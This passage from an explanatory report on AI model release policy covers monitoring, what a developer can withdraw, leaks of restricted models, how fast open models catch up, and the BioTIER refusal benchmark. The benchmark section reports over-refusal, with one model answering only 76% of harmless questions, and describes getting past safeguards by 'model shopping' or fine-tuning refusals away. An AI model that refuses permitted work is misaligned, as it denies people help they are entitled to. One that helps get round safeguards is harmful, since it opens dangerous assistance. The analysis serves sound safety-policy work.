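- If another company builds the model into its software, the developer usually doesn't know who that company's customers are. The company itself may have promised not to look at their data.
- If a customer runs the model on its own computers, the developer sees nothing after delivery.
- With open weights, the developer doesn't even know who has the model.

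BSA concluded that the organisations using a model are often better placed than its developer to monitor it. BSA's members would benefit from fewer duties, but the argument is sound for many narrow tools. The developer of a hospital risk score might see the numbers entered and the resulting scores, but only the hospital knows whether a doctor overruled a score or a manager used it to cut costs.

The customer may be the one misusing the model. An insurer that uses a planning tool to cut off care, for example, has little reason to report itself. A developer could require customers to record how often staff overrule the tool's estimates, and to let an independent auditor inspect those records. If the estimates were too short for half of patients and an insurer's staff almost never overruled them, the auditor would have good reason to ask why.

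The Institute's second draft, published after BSA's comments, calls for a monitoring plan that accounts for differences in how developers release their models. It still recommends asking distributors to watch for misuse and share what they learn.

### Comparing the threat profiles with what happened

After a year, the photo team should compare its forecast with what happened. It had expected stalkers to find 0.4 more people a year with the model. Hearing of no cases would be only weak evidence that this forecast was right. If the true number were two a year, five times the forecast, and each case had a one-in-four chance of reaching the team, the team would still have about a 61% chance of hearing of none.

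The team can learn more from events that happen more often. If it expected 20 people with apparently bad intentions to apply and 60 do, its estimate was probably too low. If the volunteer in the monitoring test uploads pictures for three weeks before anyone notices, the team has overestimated how quickly it can respond.

The team should also look for misuse that matches none of its profiles. For example, an archivist might share an account with a cousin who investigates insurance claims. That would call for a new profile and perhaps a clearer rule about sharing accounts. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends sharing verified reports of misuse with other developers and with incident databases. A team building another photo locator could then include insurance investigators in its profiles from the start.

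### What a developer can withdraw

| Release level | What the developer can withdraw | What it can't get back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | An employee's access | Anything the employee has learned or copied |
| Hosted access | One account, one feature, the latest version or the whole service | Answers that users already have |
| Copy on a customer's computers | Updates, support and permission to use the model | The copy, unless the customer deletes it |
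| Gated download | The file, for new applicants | Copies whose holders ignore a request to delete them |
| Open weights | The official file and, if hosting platforms cooperate, other public copies | Private copies and models that people have built from them |

Hosting gives the developer the most choice in how to withdraw access. If the photo team found that a new version could recognise the view from a bedroom window, the team could restore the previous version that evening. Archivists would get slightly worse estimates but could keep working. With a gated download, the team could only ask everyone on its list to delete the file.

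#### After an open release

The developer of an open-weight model can ask hosting platforms to remove dangerous copies and modified versions. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes these platforms and the companies that build on the model as the main places left to check users and monitor use. But platforms can act only on what people upload to them, and a licence's restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

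A developer can look for modified versions of its model by putting a hidden mark in the weights before release, or by comparing a suspicious model with its own for signs of common origin. According to the framework, people can defeat both methods with some effort. A developer may still catch a careless company that has copied a face matcher, but it can't use these methods to detect copies that people keep private.

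Developers of open models can also learn from misuse of similar hosted models. If many people tried to locate recent pictures of private homes through the photo team's website, the developer of an open photo locator could assume that some of its own users were doing the same. It could then warn refuges and social media companies about what the model can do. These warnings can make copies of the model less useful to a stalker, though they don't remove the copies.

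### How limits end

#### Leaks

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who asked for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. CyberScoop reported that the company would approve requests case by case. About a week later, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link to the full model. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests.

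Two US senators later wrote to Meta that its vetting seemed minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but anyone Meta approved would still have received a file they could copy.

Unauthorized users can also gain access to hosted models. A few members of a private online group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relayed Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had worked out where the model was hosted. The group had used the model continuously since the first day, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any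 effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

Despite the headline, the reports describe people using the model, not taking its weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut off the group's access, which Meta could not do once others had LLaMA's weights. But a developer can withdraw access only from people it knows about, and this group apparently kept using a restricted model until reporters heard about it.

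David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that the breach "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. The photo team has a similar problem with its 1,902 users. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of lending or losing a password in a given year, there would be about an 85% chance that at least one did.

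#### Open models that catch up

A limit can also end without a leak, when someone else publishes a model that is just as good. For large language models, researchers have measured how long this takes:

- **General ability.** Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.
- **Hacking.** In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months.
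- **Public and private tests.** *How far behind are open models?*, an undated forum post, compared results on 17 benchmarks. The gap was four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten when they were private.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities. AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks, but only models from nearly seven months earlier on long attacks against simulated networks. Tests that use public questions may also overstate open models' abilities, since a model may have trained on some of the answers.

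An average gap may not apply after a sudden advance. AISI warned that its result was not a prediction of how soon open models would match the large jump in hacking ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model on their hacking tests, was still far behind the leading American models.

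Restricted narrow tools can lose their lead just as quickly. In November 2024, six months after the AlphaFold 3 paper appeared, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a similar open-weight model that they reported was about as accurate. They could use the published description of AlphaFold 3 and public data on protein structures. A model that depends on unpublished laboratory measurements would probably take longer to match.

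### What a delay is worth

In the photo team's example, vetting prevents 20 − 0.4 = 19.6 cases a year compared with publishing the weights. If another developer publishes an equally good model after nine months, and every stalker switches to it, vetting prevents 19.6 × 9/12 = 14.7 cases in total.

The number of cases prevented depends heavily on how long the limit lasts. If photo locators caught up as fast as language models do, in four to ten months, vetting would prevent about 7 to 16 cases. If the team instead offered a gated download and the file leaked after a week, as LLaMA did, the limit would prevent only about 0.4 cases.

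Some of the 15 cases may also be postponed rather than prevented. The stalker in the team's threat profile is willing to spend more than six months, so he might wait for the open model. If five of the 15 people were later found with the open model, vetting would have prevented ten cases and delayed five.

The archives would also label about 30,000 fewer prints during those nine months, because open weights would let them label 40,000 more a year than vetted access does. That is roughly 2,000 prints for each person protected, and the ratio is the same however long the limit lasts. Archivists could label many of those prints later with the open model. But setting up the checks takes the same work whether they are useful for nine months or nine years, so a very short delay may not be worth it.

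#### Using the time

A delay is worth more if the people at risk can prepare. The team could tell refuges and social media companies what photo locators can now do, which could then warn users about posting pictures taken at home. If nine months of these warnings cut the share of stalkers who could get a usable picture from 80% to 60%, a stalker's overall chance of success with an open model would fall from 30% to 22.5% (0.60 × 0.50 × 0.75).

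Stalkers using the open model would then find 7.5 fewer people a year. If the refuges started their campaign only when the open model appeared, they would need nine months to achieve the same reduction, and stalkers would find up to six more people in the meantime (7.5 × 9/12 = 5.6). Starting early therefore protects up to six people, in addition to the 15 that vetting protects directly.

Software companies can use a delay in the same way. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Once users install the update, attackers can't exploit those flaws against them, even with an open model that can find them. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

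Defenders without access don't get the same benefit. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that in June 2026, security leaders called on the US government to lift its export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, arguing that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage. The photo team could avoid this problem by giving refuges access before any archive gets it, since refuges have the most to gain from knowing what the model can recognise.

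### When an open alternative already exists

The case for restraint is weaker if people can already get the same help elsewhere. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested how 52 language models respond to biology questions. Experts wrote 398 questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 harmless ones that they should answer. The researchers asked each model every question ten times.

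The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless questions it refused were close to dangerous subjects. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1% of the dangerous questions.

DeepSeek-V3.1, another open-weight model, had the lowest refusal rate, answering 379 of the 398 dangerous questions. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Someone who gets a refusal from Claude could therefore get an answer to almost any of these questions by trying DeepSeek. Marshall and colleagues call this "model shopping", and it takes no skill beyond knowing which models exist.

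SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes from its benchmark results that even the most robust safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are freely available. It notes that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones.

That conclusion depends on the open models being capable enough, which BioTIER does not test. It scores whether a model gave the requested information, not whether the information was correct or would help anyone in a laboratory. A weak model may answer a dangerous question wrongly and waste an attacker's time. The four-month figure also matches Epoch AI's estimate for general ability, and the gap in biology may differ.

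A refusal by the best model matters most while no open model can give equally good help. Once one can, the refusal stops only people who don't know about the open model or don't bother to try it.

Open models may also start refusing more often. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's open-weight model Beam refused or redirected an average of 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These averages cover several categories of harm, so they can't be compared directly with BioTIER's results. They also apply only to the version that Reflection AI released, since users can fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

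The safeguards on hosted models can change quickly as well. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models again in July, within weeks of the first test. The refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, though it answered about as many harmless questions as before. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. A developer that relies on a competitor's safeguards, or cites their absence to justify relaxing its own, needs to check the competitor's models regularly.

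If an open equivalent appeared, the photo team would have reason to repeat its calculation before dropping its checks. If only half of the 100 stalkers knew about the open model, vetting would still prevent about ten cases a year, because the other half would have no photo locator. The team could ask refuges and helplines which tools stalkers are using. If nearly all of them had switched to the open model, the checks would mostly exclude legitimate users such as village museums.
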